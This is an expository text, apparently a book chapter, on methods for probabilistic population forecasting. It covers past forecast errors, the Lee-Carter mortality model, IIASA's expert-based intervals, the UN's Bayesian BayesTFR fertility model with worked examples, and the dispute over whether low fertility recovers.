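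Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, summarised his own study of about 1,000 forecasts. Using a similar measure, he also found a typical error of about 0.3 points for populations close to zero growth. This gave a two-thirds interval of 255 to 323 million for the United States in 2020. He concluded that errors are moderate for 10 or 20 years, but the range much further ahead is so wide that forecasters might as well admit they don't know.

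A thousand forecasts contain much less information than a thousand independent ones would, because one unexpected baby boom makes every forecast made just before it too low. Stoto treated the errors as independent, and acknowledged that this prevented him from making joint intervals for two or more dates. His intervals also apply only to total population, so they don't help with planning schools or pensions.

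The National Research Council panel had more forecasts to work with. *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, another chapter of its 2000 report, compares UN and World Bank forecasts with later estimates of the same populations. Country forecasts were off by an average of just under 5 per cent after 5 years and 17 per cent after 30. Part of the error came from the jump-off populations, which were wrong by about 3 per cent on average. Over 30 years, mistaken fertility assumptions explained three to four times as much of the variation in error as mistaken mortality assumptions, and migration explained at least as much as fertility.

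To turn such errors into intervals, the National Research Council panel built a statistical model of the errors in four UN forecasts, dated 1973 to 1994. In the model, the error in a country's growth rate had a slowly changing part and a yearly shock. The size of these errors depended mostly on the country's own record, with a 15 per cent weight on its neighbours' records. Errors for countries in the same region had a correlation of 0.375. The panel simulated 10,000 futures around the UN's 1998 forecast and compared the results with the UN's high and low variants.

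| Forecasts 50 years ahead | Median width of 95 per cent interval | Median width of UN high–low range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries | 73% | 31% |
| 10 regions | 45% | 32% |
| World | 22% | 32% |

(Widths are percentages of the central forecast.)

The simulated intervals are narrower for regions than for countries, and narrowest for the world, because errors partly cancel, while the UN's range hardly changes. After some adjustments, including an allowance for errors in the jump-off population, the panel's 95 per cent interval for world population in 2050 was 7.9 to 10.9 billion, around the UN's medium projection of 8.9 billion.

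Each country had at most four errors at each horizon, though, and none for a horizon longer than 30 years, so the 50-year intervals depend on the model as much as on past errors. Past errors can also be unrepresentative of future ones. For the Middle East, the upper bound was more than three times the central forecast because the data covered decades of sudden migration and late, rapid fertility declines. The next 50 years may be calmer, but the method cannot allow for that.

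Some demographers lengthen the record of past errors with naive forecasts. They calculate, for instance, how wrong a forecast made in each past year would have been if it had assumed constant fertility. This gives many more errors, but they are larger than those of real forecasts, by an amount that varies. According to the panel, assuming constant growth rates would have produced about a third more error than the agencies' forecasts for countries, and about nine times as much for the world.

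### Time series and the Lee-Carter model

Another approach is to use historical rates instead of old forecasts. The forecaster fits a statistical model to a series such as the yearly TFR, then uses the model to simulate many possible continuations.

The best-known example is the mortality model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published for the United States in 1992. If d(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, then

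ln d(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) k(t) + error

Here a(x) is the average logarithm of the death rate at age x over all the years in the data. The index k(t) is one number per year for the general level of mortality, and it falls as people live longer. The coefficient b(x) is the change in the logarithm of the death rate at age x when the index rises by 1. Many combinations of b and k fit equally well, so the forecaster chooses one by requiring the b(x) to add up to 1 and the k(t) to add up to 0. If b(x) is 0.02 at some age and k falls by 10, the logarithm of the death rate falls by 0.2, so the rate itself falls by 18 per cent.

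The model reduces a large table of death rates to one series, k(t), and the forecaster only has to project that. Lee and Carter used a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + c + e(t)

Each year the index moves by a constant c, which is negative when mortality is falling, plus a random shock e(t) with standard deviation s. After h years, the independent shocks have a total variance of h × s². The forecaster must also estimate c, as the average of n past yearly changes, and this estimate has a variance of s²/n. An error in c repeats itself every year, so after h years it contributes h² × s²/n. Together, the variance of the forecast index is

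s² × (h + h²/n)

Suppose that c is −0.4, s is 0.6 and n is 50. The central forecast after 25 years is a fall of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √37.5, or about 3.7. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 2.8 to a fall of 17.2. For the age group with b(x) = 0.02, this means a death rate between 5 and 29 per cent lower than today's. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a third of the variance at 25 years and half at 50 years.

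This method assumes that mortality keeps declining at one average pace and that the b(x) do not change. The estimate of c is the average yearly change in the index, which equals the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last values. A year of unusually high mortality at either end can therefore shift the whole forecast.

In 1994, Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar, a biologist, combined this model with a time series model for US fertility. They simulated paths for both, ran the cohort-component method on each pair of paths, and took their intervals from the results. Fertility was harder to model because the TFR in rich countries does not reliably return to a fixed average, so an unconstrained model gives extremely wide intervals at long horizons. Lee and Tuljapurkar used a transformation to keep fertility between 0 and 4 children per woman, and set its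 long-run average in advance instead of estimating it.

Other forecasters also had to use judgement to limit their intervals. Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham, in the collection that Lutz and Goldstein edited, describe how two Dutch demographers first obtained a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman for 2050. After studying first, second and later births separately, they narrowed it to 1.1 to 2.3, about half the original width. For Norway, Keilman had discarded any simulation in which fertility went outside the range of 0.5 to 4. These corrections are sensible, but they make a long-range time-series interval for fertility depend heavily on somebody's opinion of what is plausible.

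The choice of model matters at least as much. *Probabilistic World Population Projections Based on Expert Opinion* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 1996) collected nine projections of the US population around 2065, made around 1990. One time-series model, fitted to the logarithm of total population, gave a 95 per cent interval of about 550 to 836 million. The interval attributed to the Census Bureau, 207 to 456 million, was entirely below that range.

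### Turning experts' ranges into distributions

Lutz and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, concluded from such contradictions that every projection rests on judgement, so forecasters should make the judgement explicit. They objected to time-series models because these draw mostly on short-run movements and produce error bounds that policymakers and others without statistical training find hard to judge. They also doubted the use of past errors. If one forecast for a country is 10 million and another is 20 million, and past forecasts missed by 15 per cent on average, a policymaker would care more about the gap between the forecasts than about the 15 per cent.

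In their own method, Lutz and colleagues asked groups of experts for low, central and high values of fertility, life expectancy and migration in 13 world regions. They assumed that the range from low to high covered 90 per cent of possible outcomes and fitted a normal distribution to it. The middle 90 per cent of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations. For fertility in North America in 2010, the range was 1.4 to 2.3 children per woman, which gives a mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.9 ÷ 3.29, or about 0.27.

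The computer then drew a value at random from each distribution and joined these values to the current levels with straight lines. It did this 4,000 times, each time running a full population projection. The median for world population in 2050 was 10.0 billion, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.1 to 12.0 billion. By 2100 the interval had widened to 5.7 to 17.3 billion.

Expert judgement can be used in places with no usable historical series, which is its great advantage. Its weak point is the 90 per cent probability attached to the experts' ranges. The National Research Council panel objected that experts are often overconfident. The question put to them is also ambiguous, since an expert might give a range for fertility in a single year or for its average over decades. The IIASA team did not document a systematic procedure for turning the experts' discussions into numbers, and it set the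 trends for the years after 2030–2035 itself.

If the coverage of a range is misjudged, the intervals based on it will have the wrong width. If the North American range of 1.4 to 2.3 covered only 70 per cent of outcomes rather than 90, the standard deviation would be 0.43 instead of 0.27, and every fertility interval based on it should be about 1.6 times as wide. Nobody could compare the range with the outcome until 2010, and a single outcome would not show whether the range covered 90 per cent or 70.

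### One draw for a century, or a new shock every year

In the 1996 method, a single random number fixed a region's fertility for the whole projection. If the number was high, fertility stayed above the central path until 2100. Such forecasts are called random scenarios, and like the UN's variants they leave out booms followed by busts. A fully stochastic forecast, such as Lee and Tuljapurkar's, adds new random shocks every year, so a path can cross the central one many times.

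Tuljapurkar, Lee and Qi Li compared the two types in the Lutz and Goldstein collection. They began with a population that has no age groups, only a yearly growth rate, and gave both methods the same long-run mean and variance. The table below simplifies their set-up and uses made-up numbers. The growth rate is known at the start, and 50 years later its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points under every method. The entries are standard deviations of total population, in per cent.

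| Years ahead | Random scenario (one draw, straight line) | Yearly shocks, 90% of each deviation carried over | Yearly shocks, 50% carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

In the random scenario, every year's error has the same sign, so errors never cancel. They start small and then build up quickly. With yearly shocks, the forecast is uncertain almost immediately, but years above and below the expected rates later offset each other, especially if each deviation fades fast. Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li show that the variance of a random scenario grows with the square of time, while that of a stochastic forecast eventually grows in proportion to time. So if real rates fluctuate, a random scenario's intervals are too narrow for the first decades and can be too wide by the end of a century.

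In their comparison for the United States, with full age structure, the gap was much bigger. The stochastic forecast had far wider intervals than the random scenario for total population, births and the old-age dependency ratio, although the central forecasts were close. Most of that gap came from the inputs, because their random scenario used an official fertility range of only 1.6 to 2.2 children, considerably narrower than the range given by the experts at IIASA. But random scenarios in general have strong persistence. Ninety years into the random-scenario forecast, the dependency ratio still had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with its starting values, compared with about 0.3 after 25 years in the stochastic forecast.

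Lutz and his colleagues had admitted in 1996 that straight lines were unsuitable for short-term forecasts. They revised the method in *The End of World Population Growth* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2001). They modelled each year's fertility as its expected value plus a moving average of 31 yearly shocks, so the effect of a shock faded over about a generation. The resulting 80 per cent interval for world population in 2100 was 5.6 to 12.1 billion, with a median of 8.4 billion.

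The revision settled most of the original dispute, but the assumptions about correlation remained. In the main forecast, deviations in fertility had a correlation of 0.7 between regions, and those in life expectancy 0.9. With correlations of 0 for fertility and 0.7 for life expectancy, the 80 per cent interval for 2100 narrowed from 6.5 to 4.0 billion people. Lutz and colleagues say that no data exist to estimate how deviations persist over time in each region, so they chose those values by argument. Their main result, a chance of about 85 per cent that the world's population would stop growing before 2100, hardly changed under the alternative assumptions.

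### Combining the sources

The Uncertain Population of Europe project used all three sources to forecast the populations of 18 countries from 2003 to 2050. These were the 15 European Union members at the time, plus Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. The project's demographers estimated the volatility of the rates from long national series, compared the results with the errors of old forecasts, and used their own judgement about future levels. They then ran 3,000 simulations for each country. The wider of the two French forecasts compared in the previous section came from this project. Checking the sources against each other guards against a single bad assumption, but it requires national statistics that go back generations, and these 18 countries have some of the best in the world.

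*A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) proposes a more recent method that needs much less input. It keeps an existing cohort-component forecast and takes only the width of the interval from a time-series model. Swanson and Tayman divide each year's population since 1950 by the country's land area, fit a standard model to the resulting density, and calculate how far the 95 per cent limits lie from the model's central forecast, as a percentage of that forecast. For Estonia in 2050, the distance was about 42 per cent. Applying this percentage to the US Census Bureau's forecast of 970,580 people gives an interval of roughly 559,000 to 1,382,000.

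When Swanson and Tayman used the method to forecast the world's population, their intervals were similar to the UN's but showed more uncertainty. In Washington State, their intervals were wider than Bayesian ones for Ferry County, which has about 7,500 people, but much narrower after 20 and 30 years for King County, which has 2.7 million.

The method takes little work and runs in ordinary statistical software. But land area is practically constant, so dividing population by it leaves percentage changes the same, and the method amounts to extrapolating total population. It gives no intervals for births, deaths or age groups. The similarity of its intervals to the UN's is also weak support, since both sets could be too narrow or too wide.

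### Countries in the middle of fertility decline

All these methods have trouble with the countries whose future is most uncertain. Suppose a country's TFR stayed at 6.5 for decades and then fell to 5 within 15 years. A random walk with the recent drift of −0.1 a year would take fertility to zero in another 50 years, and a model that returns to the country's historical average would send it back above 6. Neither is believable, and more careful fitting wouldn't help, because the country's own past contains no information about how its decline will end. The forecaster could impose a floor, but the choice of floor would then determine the forecast.

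The National Research Council panel noted that few, if any, developing countries have the records that time-series models need. Where censuses are rare, the yearly figures in international databases are partly reconstructed, and a smooth reconstruction makes a population look more predictable than it is. A method like Swanson and Tayman's would then produce intervals that are too narrow.

Past errors give each such country only three or four data points, which combine errors in forecasting fertility with errors from migration and the census. Experts can give a range for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, but that range can't be used as the interval for Niger. The panel doubted that anyone could find enough experts to set ranges for every country and keep them up to date.

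The panel did see one regularity to build on, which is that fertility declines tend to follow a fairly consistent pattern across countries once they are under way. Nobody knows beforehand when a decline will start. The panel also suggested research on whether forecasters could make up for missing data in one country by using parameters from another.

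## The Bayesian model of future fertility

BayesTFR is the name of both the fertility model behind the UN's projections and the software that fits it. The model bases its forecasts on the pattern that fertility declines share. In 2004 Thomas Buettner of the UN Population Division was looking for someone to improve its methods, and Tuljapurkar suggested Raftery because of his work on bowhead whales (Alexander and Raftery, 2024, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*). Raftery and Leontine Alkema, then a doctoral student, developed the model with the UN's demographers. *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) describes it in full.

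### Prior, posterior and prediction

Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to describe anything unknown, including fixed quantities such as the average pace at which a country's fertility falls. The prior distribution gives the probabilities of the possible values before the analyst looks at the country's own data. To get the posterior distribution, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

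To make a forecast, the analyst draws a value of the pace from the posterior, simulates the future with it, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated futures form the posterior predictive distribution. They differ partly because the analyst does not know the true pace, and partly because fertility fluctuates around that pace.

Suppose that fertility in each country falls at a constant average pace. Across the world, these paces have a mean of 0.5 children per woman per five years and a standard deviation of 0.2, and this distribution is the prior. In any five-year period, the actual fall differs from the country's average pace by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. One country has data for two five-year periods, with an average fall of 0.2 per period.

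If all the distributions are normal, the posterior mean is an average of 0.5 and 0.2, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the world's 0.5 is 1/0.2² = 25, and the weight on the country's 0.2, which is the average of two falls, is 2/0.3² = 22.2. The estimated pace is therefore (25 × 0.5 + 22.2 × 0.2) / 47.2 = 0.36. The table shows how the estimate changes with the length of the country's record, if its falls always average 0.2.

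| Falls on record | Weight on the country's own record | Estimated pace | Standard deviation of the pace | Standard deviation of the total fall over the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

An analyst who used only the country's two falls would estimate a pace of 0.20, and the last column would show 1.47. Including data from other countries reduces the figure in that column to 1.14.

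In a Bayesian hierarchical model, the analyst estimates the mean and spread of the world distribution from all countries at the same time as the value for each country. If countries are much alike, the estimated spread is small and each country's estimate is pulled strongly towards the world mean. Statisticians call this pooling, or borrowing strength. *Bayesian Demography* (Bijak and Bryant, 2019) describes each country's fertility curve in the UN's model as a compromise between that country's data and the typical profile of all countries.

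Pooling data across countries is almost unavoidable because each country has few observations with which to fit the model's five-parameter curve of fertility decline. The UN's series start in 1950, so when Alkema and colleagues built the model, no country had more than 11 five-year changes from its decline, and many had fewer.

### Three phases

Alkema and colleagues divide a country's fertility history into three phases. In Phase I, women have many children, often six or seven, and the TFR fluctuates without a lasting fall. In Phase II, the fertility transition, the TFR falls to about replacement level or below. In Phase III, fertility is low, and the original model assumes it recovers towards replacement level. Every country has left Phase I, so projections need equations only for the other two.

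Fixed rules set the boundaries between phases. Phase II starts at the most recent peak within half a child of the country's highest recorded TFR, as long as that peak is above 5.5. If the peak is lower, the model assumes that the decline began before 1950. The rule other demographers had used, which dated the start of a transition from the first 5 per cent fall, gave 1995–2000 for Mozambique, although fertility there had already been falling slowly for some time. Phase III starts when the TFR rises in two consecutive five-year periods while below 2. By 2005–2010, this had happened in 20 countries, all European except Singapore and the United States.

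### The decline function

In Phase II, the TFR in the next five-year period equals the current TFR, minus an expected decline, plus a random error. The expected decline depends on the country and on its current TFR, but not on the date. It is small when fertility is very high, largest in the middle of the transition, and small again near the end. The UN's demographers already described this pattern with a double logistic function, which is the difference between two S-shaped curves:

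```
g(f) = d × [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ3) × (f − Δ4 − Δ3/2)))
           − 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ1) × (f − U + Δ1/2))) ]
```

Here f is the current TFR, g(f) is the expected decline over the next five years, and U = Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4 is the TFR at which the decline begins. The constant 2 ln 9 makes each S-shaped curve go from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range equal to its Δ. The table lists the five parameters with their meanings and made-up values.

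| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Upper limit on the expected decline in five years | 0.8 |
| Δ1 | Range of TFR over which the decline speeds up, from 10 to about 80 per cent of d | 1 (from 6.5 to 5.5) |
| Δ2 | Range over which the decline is fastest, at 80 to 100 per cent of d | 2 (from 5.5 to 3.5) |
| Δ3 | Range over which the decline slows down again | 2 (from 3.5 to 1.5) |
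| Δ4 | TFR at which the decline has slowed to 10 per cent of d | 1.5 |

With these values, the expected five-year decline is 0.79 at a TFR of 4.5, 0.72 at 5.5 and 3.5, 0.40 at 6.0 and 2.5, and 0.08 at 6.5 and 1.5. Without random errors, the TFR would fall from 6.5 to about 2.1 in 50 years. It would still be 5.9 after 20 years, then fall by 2.8 over the next 20.

Each country in BayesTFR has its own five parameters, which come from world distributions, instead of one of the UN's three preset curves. The model restricts d to between 0.25 and 2.5 children, because the fastest fall on record, in China, was about 2 children in five years. To keep d within these limits, Alkema and colleagues give a normal distribution to log((d − 0.25)/(2.5 − d)), which can take any value, instead of to d itself. They use the same kind of transformation to keep Δ4 between 1 and 2.5. The other three ranges enter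 the model as shares of the distance from U to Δ4.

They considered adding a regional level between the country and the world, but decided against it because neighbouring countries can differ greatly. For example, fertility fell quickly in Zimbabwe but slowly in Mozambique, which borders it.

The model does not include causes of fertility decline, such as schooling or contraception. Alkema and colleagues argue that including them would require projecting them far into the future, and that they may be harder to predict than fertility itself. Without them, the forecasts assume that the conditions behind past declines will persist. The United Nations acknowledges this assumption in its 2024 methodology report, and notes that fertility could fall faster than its medium projection if girls' education and access to family planning improved faster than in the past.

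### Random errors

Actual declines are scattered around the curve. Alkema and colleagues found that the scatter was widest at a TFR of about 4 to 5 and had narrowed over time. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2022) gives a formula for the standard deviation of this scatter. It peaks at *σ*0 when the TFR is *S*, and falls by *a* for each child above *S* and by *b* for each child below it. For example, if *σ*0 is 0.30, *S* is 4.5, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.08, the standard deviation is 0.20 at a TFR of 6.5 and 0.14 at a TFR of 2.5. An additional factor increases the standard deviation for years before 1975.

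The original model treated the errors of successive five-year periods as independent. When the UN moved to yearly data, Liu and colleagues found that this assumption no longer worked, because in some major countries the errors of neighbouring years had a correlation of about 0.7. If fertility falls more slowly than expected one year, it usually does so the next year too. The sum of five yearly errors with that correlation has a standard deviation 1.75 times that of the sum of five independent errors. Ignoring the correlation would therefore make the intervals too narrow, so the yearly version includes it.

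### Fitting the model

With five parameters for each of nearly 200 countries, plus those of the world distributions, there is no formula for the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a sample from it instead. The computer starts with an arbitrary set of parameter values and proposes a small random change. If the new values are more probable, given the data and the priors, it moves to them. If they are less probable, it moves only some of the time, such as half the time when they are half as probable. After many steps, the share of time it has spent around any set of values matches their posterior probability, so the list of visited values is a sample from the posterior. Each move depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the computer never needs the rescaling factor, which is usually too hard to calculate.

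Alkema and colleagues ran 100,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000 because those could still reflect the arbitrary starting point. For its 2024 edition, the UN ran ten chains of 25,000 steps each.

### One trajectory, step by step

To simulate one possible future for a country, the computer draws one set of parameters from the MCMC sample and keeps it for the whole trajectory. In each period, it calculates the expected decline from the curve, draws a random error and updates the TFR. Suppose a country now has a TFR of 4.5 and the draw produced the example values above for the curve and the errors.

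| Period | TFR before | Expected change | Random error | TFR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | −0.79 | +0.15 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 3.86 | −0.76 | −0.20 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.90 | −0.57 | +0.09 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 2.42 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.91 | −0.17 | −0.08 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 1.66 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 1.49 | −0.08 | +0.10 | 1.51 |
| 8 (Phase III) | 1.51 | +0.06 | −0.04 | 1.53 |

A simulated country enters Phase III once its TFR has fallen to Δ4 or lower and then rises. In this trajectory, the TFR drops below 1.5 in period 6 and rises in period 7, so the Phase III equation applies from period 8. Another trajectory for the same country with different parameters and errors might reach Phase III 30 years later, at a TFR of 1.2. If an error would take the TFR below zero or above U, the computer draws a new error. Since the 2012 edition of its projections, the UN has used country-specific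 long-run levels in Phase III, and in the 2024 edition the lower limit on the TFR is 0.5.

BayesTFR combines a random scenario with a fully stochastic forecast. In each simulated trajectory, a single draw of parameters represents uncertainty about how fast the country's fertility will decline, and random errors make the TFR fluctuate around that path.

### India, Thailand and Mozambique

The posterior curves for Thailand and India follow each country's own record. At their fastest, the declines in fertility were about one child per woman every five years in Thailand and about 0.4 in India. None of the UN's preset curves could have described both countries well.

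Mozambique had gone through only a short part of its fertility transition by 2010. Its own data contain little information about how fast fertility will fall at TFRs of 4 or 3, so the model relies mostly on the experience of other countries, which varied a lot. Within the 95 per cent interval for the curve, the maximum decline ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8 children per five years. A fall of three children in the TFR would take 50 years at the slowest of these rates and less than 20 at the fastest.

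These differences carry over to the forecasts, which Alkema and colleagues made from data up to 2010.

| Country | TFR 2005–2010 | Median 2045–2050 | 80% interval | Median 2095–2100 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.52–2.02 | 1.97 | 1.68–2.26 |
| India | 2.76 | 1.83 | 1.37–2.31 | 1.75 | 1.28–2.13 |
| Mozambique | 5.11 | 2.61 | 1.85–3.42 | 1.83 | 1.32–2.41 |

For 2045–2050, Mozambique's interval is 1.57 children wide, compared with 0.94 for India and 0.50 for Italy, partly because Mozambique's fertility has further to fall. Its interval narrows to about 1.1 by the end of the century, because most of the simulated transitions, fast or slow, are over by then.

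The wide interval also includes other forecasters' differing projections. For Mozambique in 2045–2050, the UN's old method gave 2.4 children per woman and the US Census Bureau projected 3.2, both inside the 80 per cent interval.

### Low fertility, worked by hand

The equation for Phase III is simple enough for a pocket calculator. In the original version it is

TFR next = 2.1 + 0.906 × (TFR now − 2.1) + error

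and the error has a standard deviation of 0.09. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model. The long-run mean, 2.1, is about replacement level, and Alkema and colleagues fixed it in advance. They estimated the other two numbers from the 52 five-year changes in the 20 countries that had reached Phase III.

In each five-year period, the expected gap between the TFR and 2.1 shrinks to 90.6 per cent of its previous size. Italy's TFR started at 1.38, a gap of 0.72. Eight periods later, in 2045–2050, the expected gap is 0.72 × 0.906⁸ = 0.33, which gives a TFR of 1.77. After 18 periods the gap is 0.12 and the TFR is 1.98. The gap halves about every 35 years.

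The spread comes from the errors. If V is the variance of the TFR in one period, the variance in the next is 0.906² × V + 0.09². In the distant future the two are equal, so

V = 0.09² / (1 − 0.906²) = 0.0081 / 0.179 = 0.045

and the standard deviation is 0.213. The long-run 80 per cent interval is 2.1 ± 1.28 × 0.213, or 1.83 to 2.37. The 95 per cent interval is 2.1 ± 1.96 × 0.213, or 1.68 to 2.52.

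After n periods, the variance is 1 − 0.906²ⁿ times its long-run value. After eight periods it is 79 per cent of that value, so the standard deviation is 0.19 and Italy's 80 per cent interval for 2045–2050 is 1.53 to 2.02. The full simulation gave 1.52 to 2.02.

The forecasts depend heavily on the fixed long-run mean of 2.1, which the 52 data points did not influence. In the long run, a TFR of 1.3 is 3.8 standard deviations below that mean, so the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that fertility will be that low or lower. If the mean were 1.6, Italy's expected TFR would be 1.50 in 2045–2050 and 1.56 at the end of the century, instead of 1.77 and 1.98.

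### The dispute over recovery

The UN first used the model's medians as its official fertility projections in its 2010 edition. Projected fertility rose in many low-fertility countries, and the assumption behind the increase drew criticism. In a 2012 paper, the demographers Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu examined South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. According to Raftery and colleagues' summary of the paper, the statistical offices of these places projected lower fertility than the UN did, and surveys of people's intentions gave no sign that they would soon want more children. The case for recovery rested largely on European experience, which nobody had shown to apply to East Asia.

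There was evidence for recovery in the countries that had reached Phase III, where the TFR had tended to rise, and had risen more where it was lower. Some of the rise has a mechanical explanation, which the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney described in 1998. When women postpone births, the TFR falls temporarily even if they end up with the same number of children. If the average age at childbearing rises by 0.1 years every year, the TFR is about 10 per cent lower than it would be otherwise, so if women will have 1.8 children each, the TFR is 1.62. Once the postponement stops, the TFR returns to 1.8. But this effect supports a recovery only to the number of children women actually have, which may be well below 2.1.

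The data also had a selection problem. A country enters Phase III only after its TFR has risen twice in a row, so the estimates of how fertility recovers come only from countries where it has begun to recover, and leave out those where it fell and stayed low. The simulations favor recovery too. In the original model, the expected decline is zero once the TFR is 1 or less, so the TFR is then as likely to rise as to fall in each period, and the first rise moves the country into the recovery phase. A country with a TFR of 0.9 therefore has an even chance of starting to recover within five years, whatever its recent trend.

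Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they changed the model to allow for it. Each country now has its own long-run mean and its own speed of return, both drawn from world distributions, like the parameters of the decline function. The average of the long-run means can take any value up to 2.1, a limit they chose because critics had only ever called 2.1 too high. When they fitted the new version to the 21 countries then in Phase III, the projections barely changed for 20 of them. The exception was Singapore, whose long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5. That supports Basten, Coleman and Gu, though Singapore was the only one of the five East Asian economies in the group. The UN adopted the new version for its 2012 edition. Alexander and Raftery recall that the estimated world average was 1.85, the level that the UN's demographers had assumed before they had a statistical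 model.

Later data give less support to the idea that fertility recovers after falling below replacement. Singapore's TFR was 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 ten years earlier, according to АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), a Russian news report. The United States was once the only country whose fertility had fallen below replacement and then fully recovered, but its TFR is now 1.6, a record low, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). The original Phase III equation, starting from the American TFR of 2.09 in 2005–2010, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.79 to 2.40 for 2025–2030. If the TFR stays near 1.6, it will be about three standard deviations below the forecast. АПН also describes a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who found a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and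 no sign that fertility was stabilising in any of them. A country's long-run trend can be downward despite a temporary rise, so this finding does not contradict the earlier recoveries, but it does raise the question of whether they last.

The UN's assumptions have moved in the same direction. In the 2024 edition, 39 countries and areas are in Phase III, including Japan and Hong Kong. South Korea and Singapore are not, so the UN projects both with the Phase II model until a simulated rise in fertility takes them into Phase III. The upper limit of 2.1 on the world average remains. For the 39 countries and areas, the projected average TFR in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.33 to 1.85, all well below replacement.

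The UN still expects some recovery in countries with very low fertility, although its methodology report says that such increases are not universal. Where fertility has long been low with no sign of a rise, the UN projects that it will stay low in the near future. The report supports this with the "low fertility trap" hypothesis, which holds that low fertility can sustain itself, for instance because people who grow up in small families want small families. The 2024 edition still has the selection problem, because its 39 countries and areas are those where fertility has already risen, and this probably biases the long-run levels upwards.

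### A more flexible decline curve

The double logistic function can have only one peak, so it does not fit well when a decline speeds up late, or stalls and resumes. Susmann and Alkema (2023), in *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model*, give the example of Zambia, where recent declines grew larger as the TFR fell. The median BayesTFR curve did not capture this.

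They replaced the function with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that join at points called knots. They required only that the TFR is never expected to rise and that its expected decline shrinks to zero as the TFR approaches 1. The data determine the rest of the shape. Pooling works as before, except that the world distributions now apply to the spline's coefficients.

The new curve follows Zambia's declines more closely and gives lower median forecasts for Zambia and Angola. For Afghanistan, it gives a smaller decline than BayesTFR does. The medians for Cameroon, Chad and Congo hardly change, but the intervals are wider. Countries early in their transition have no data of their own at low TFRs, and a forecaster who imposes a fixed formula at those levels will be too confident if the formula is wrong.

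Which model forecasts better depends on the test. When Susmann and Alkema fitted both models to data from before 2003 and compared the forecasts with each country's latest figure, the typical error was 0.21 children for their preferred spline and 0.25 for BayesTFR. BayesTFR had the smaller typical error with data up to 2008 (0.11 against 0.12) and up to 2013 (0.035 against 0.054). The spline's clearest advantage was in Africa, in the test with data from before 2003. There, 19 per cent of outcomes were above BayesTFR's 80 per cent intervals and none were below, which means fertility had fallen more slowly than BayesTFR had forecast. With the spline, 12 per cent were above. But the spline's intervals were also about 17 per cent wider, so some of the improvement came from the extra width rather than a better curve.

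The spline covers only Phase II and uses the same fixed rules for the boundaries between phases, so it has no bearing on the dispute over recovery. Susmann and Alkema fixed the number of knots in the spline, so their intervals do not include uncertainty about how many knots to use.

### Uncertainty about the past

The original model treats the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. The UN estimated China's fertility in 2005–2010 at 1.77 children per woman, but several studies put the true figure at about 1.5. The error in the estimates is small for countries with complete birth registration. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, count about 80 such countries. In the other 120 or so, the estimates rely on censuses and surveys, which can miss births or date them wrongly.

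Liu and Raftery added a level to the model that treats the true TFR in each past period as unknown. In this level, every published figure equals the true value plus the bias of its source plus a random error. They estimated the bias and the size of the error for each type of source by comparing its figures with the UN's own estimates.

In Nigeria, direct estimates of the TFR from the Demographic and Health Surveys were too high by 0.11 on average, with an error of 0.38. Indirect estimates from malaria surveys were too high by 0.75, with an error of 1.09. Suppose that in one year the direct estimate is 5.9 and the indirect estimate is 6.9. Subtracting the biases gives 5.79 and 6.15. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error, as in the example of the constant pace, gives a combined estimate of 5.83, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The direct estimate gets about 89 per cent of the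 weight because its error is smaller. The full model also uses the decline curve and the figures for neighbouring years, which narrows the range further.

Each simulated future then starts from a different simulated past. One trajectory for Nigeria might start at 5.5 children per woman and another at 5.9, and the two also have different decline curves, because the pace of decline is estimated from the past. Liu and Raftery apply the phase rules to each simulated past separately, so a country may have finished its transition in some trajectories and not in others.

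For Nigeria, the median forecast hardly changed but the intervals became wider. In countries with good registration, mostly in Europe and North America, the forecasts stayed much the same. In a hold-out test on all countries, the change raised the coverage of the 80 per cent intervals from 74 to 80 per cent. The countries with the poorest data also tend to have the highest fertility, so the old intervals were too narrow where fertility matters most for the future size of the world's population. The UN has taken this uncertainty into account since its 2022 edition.

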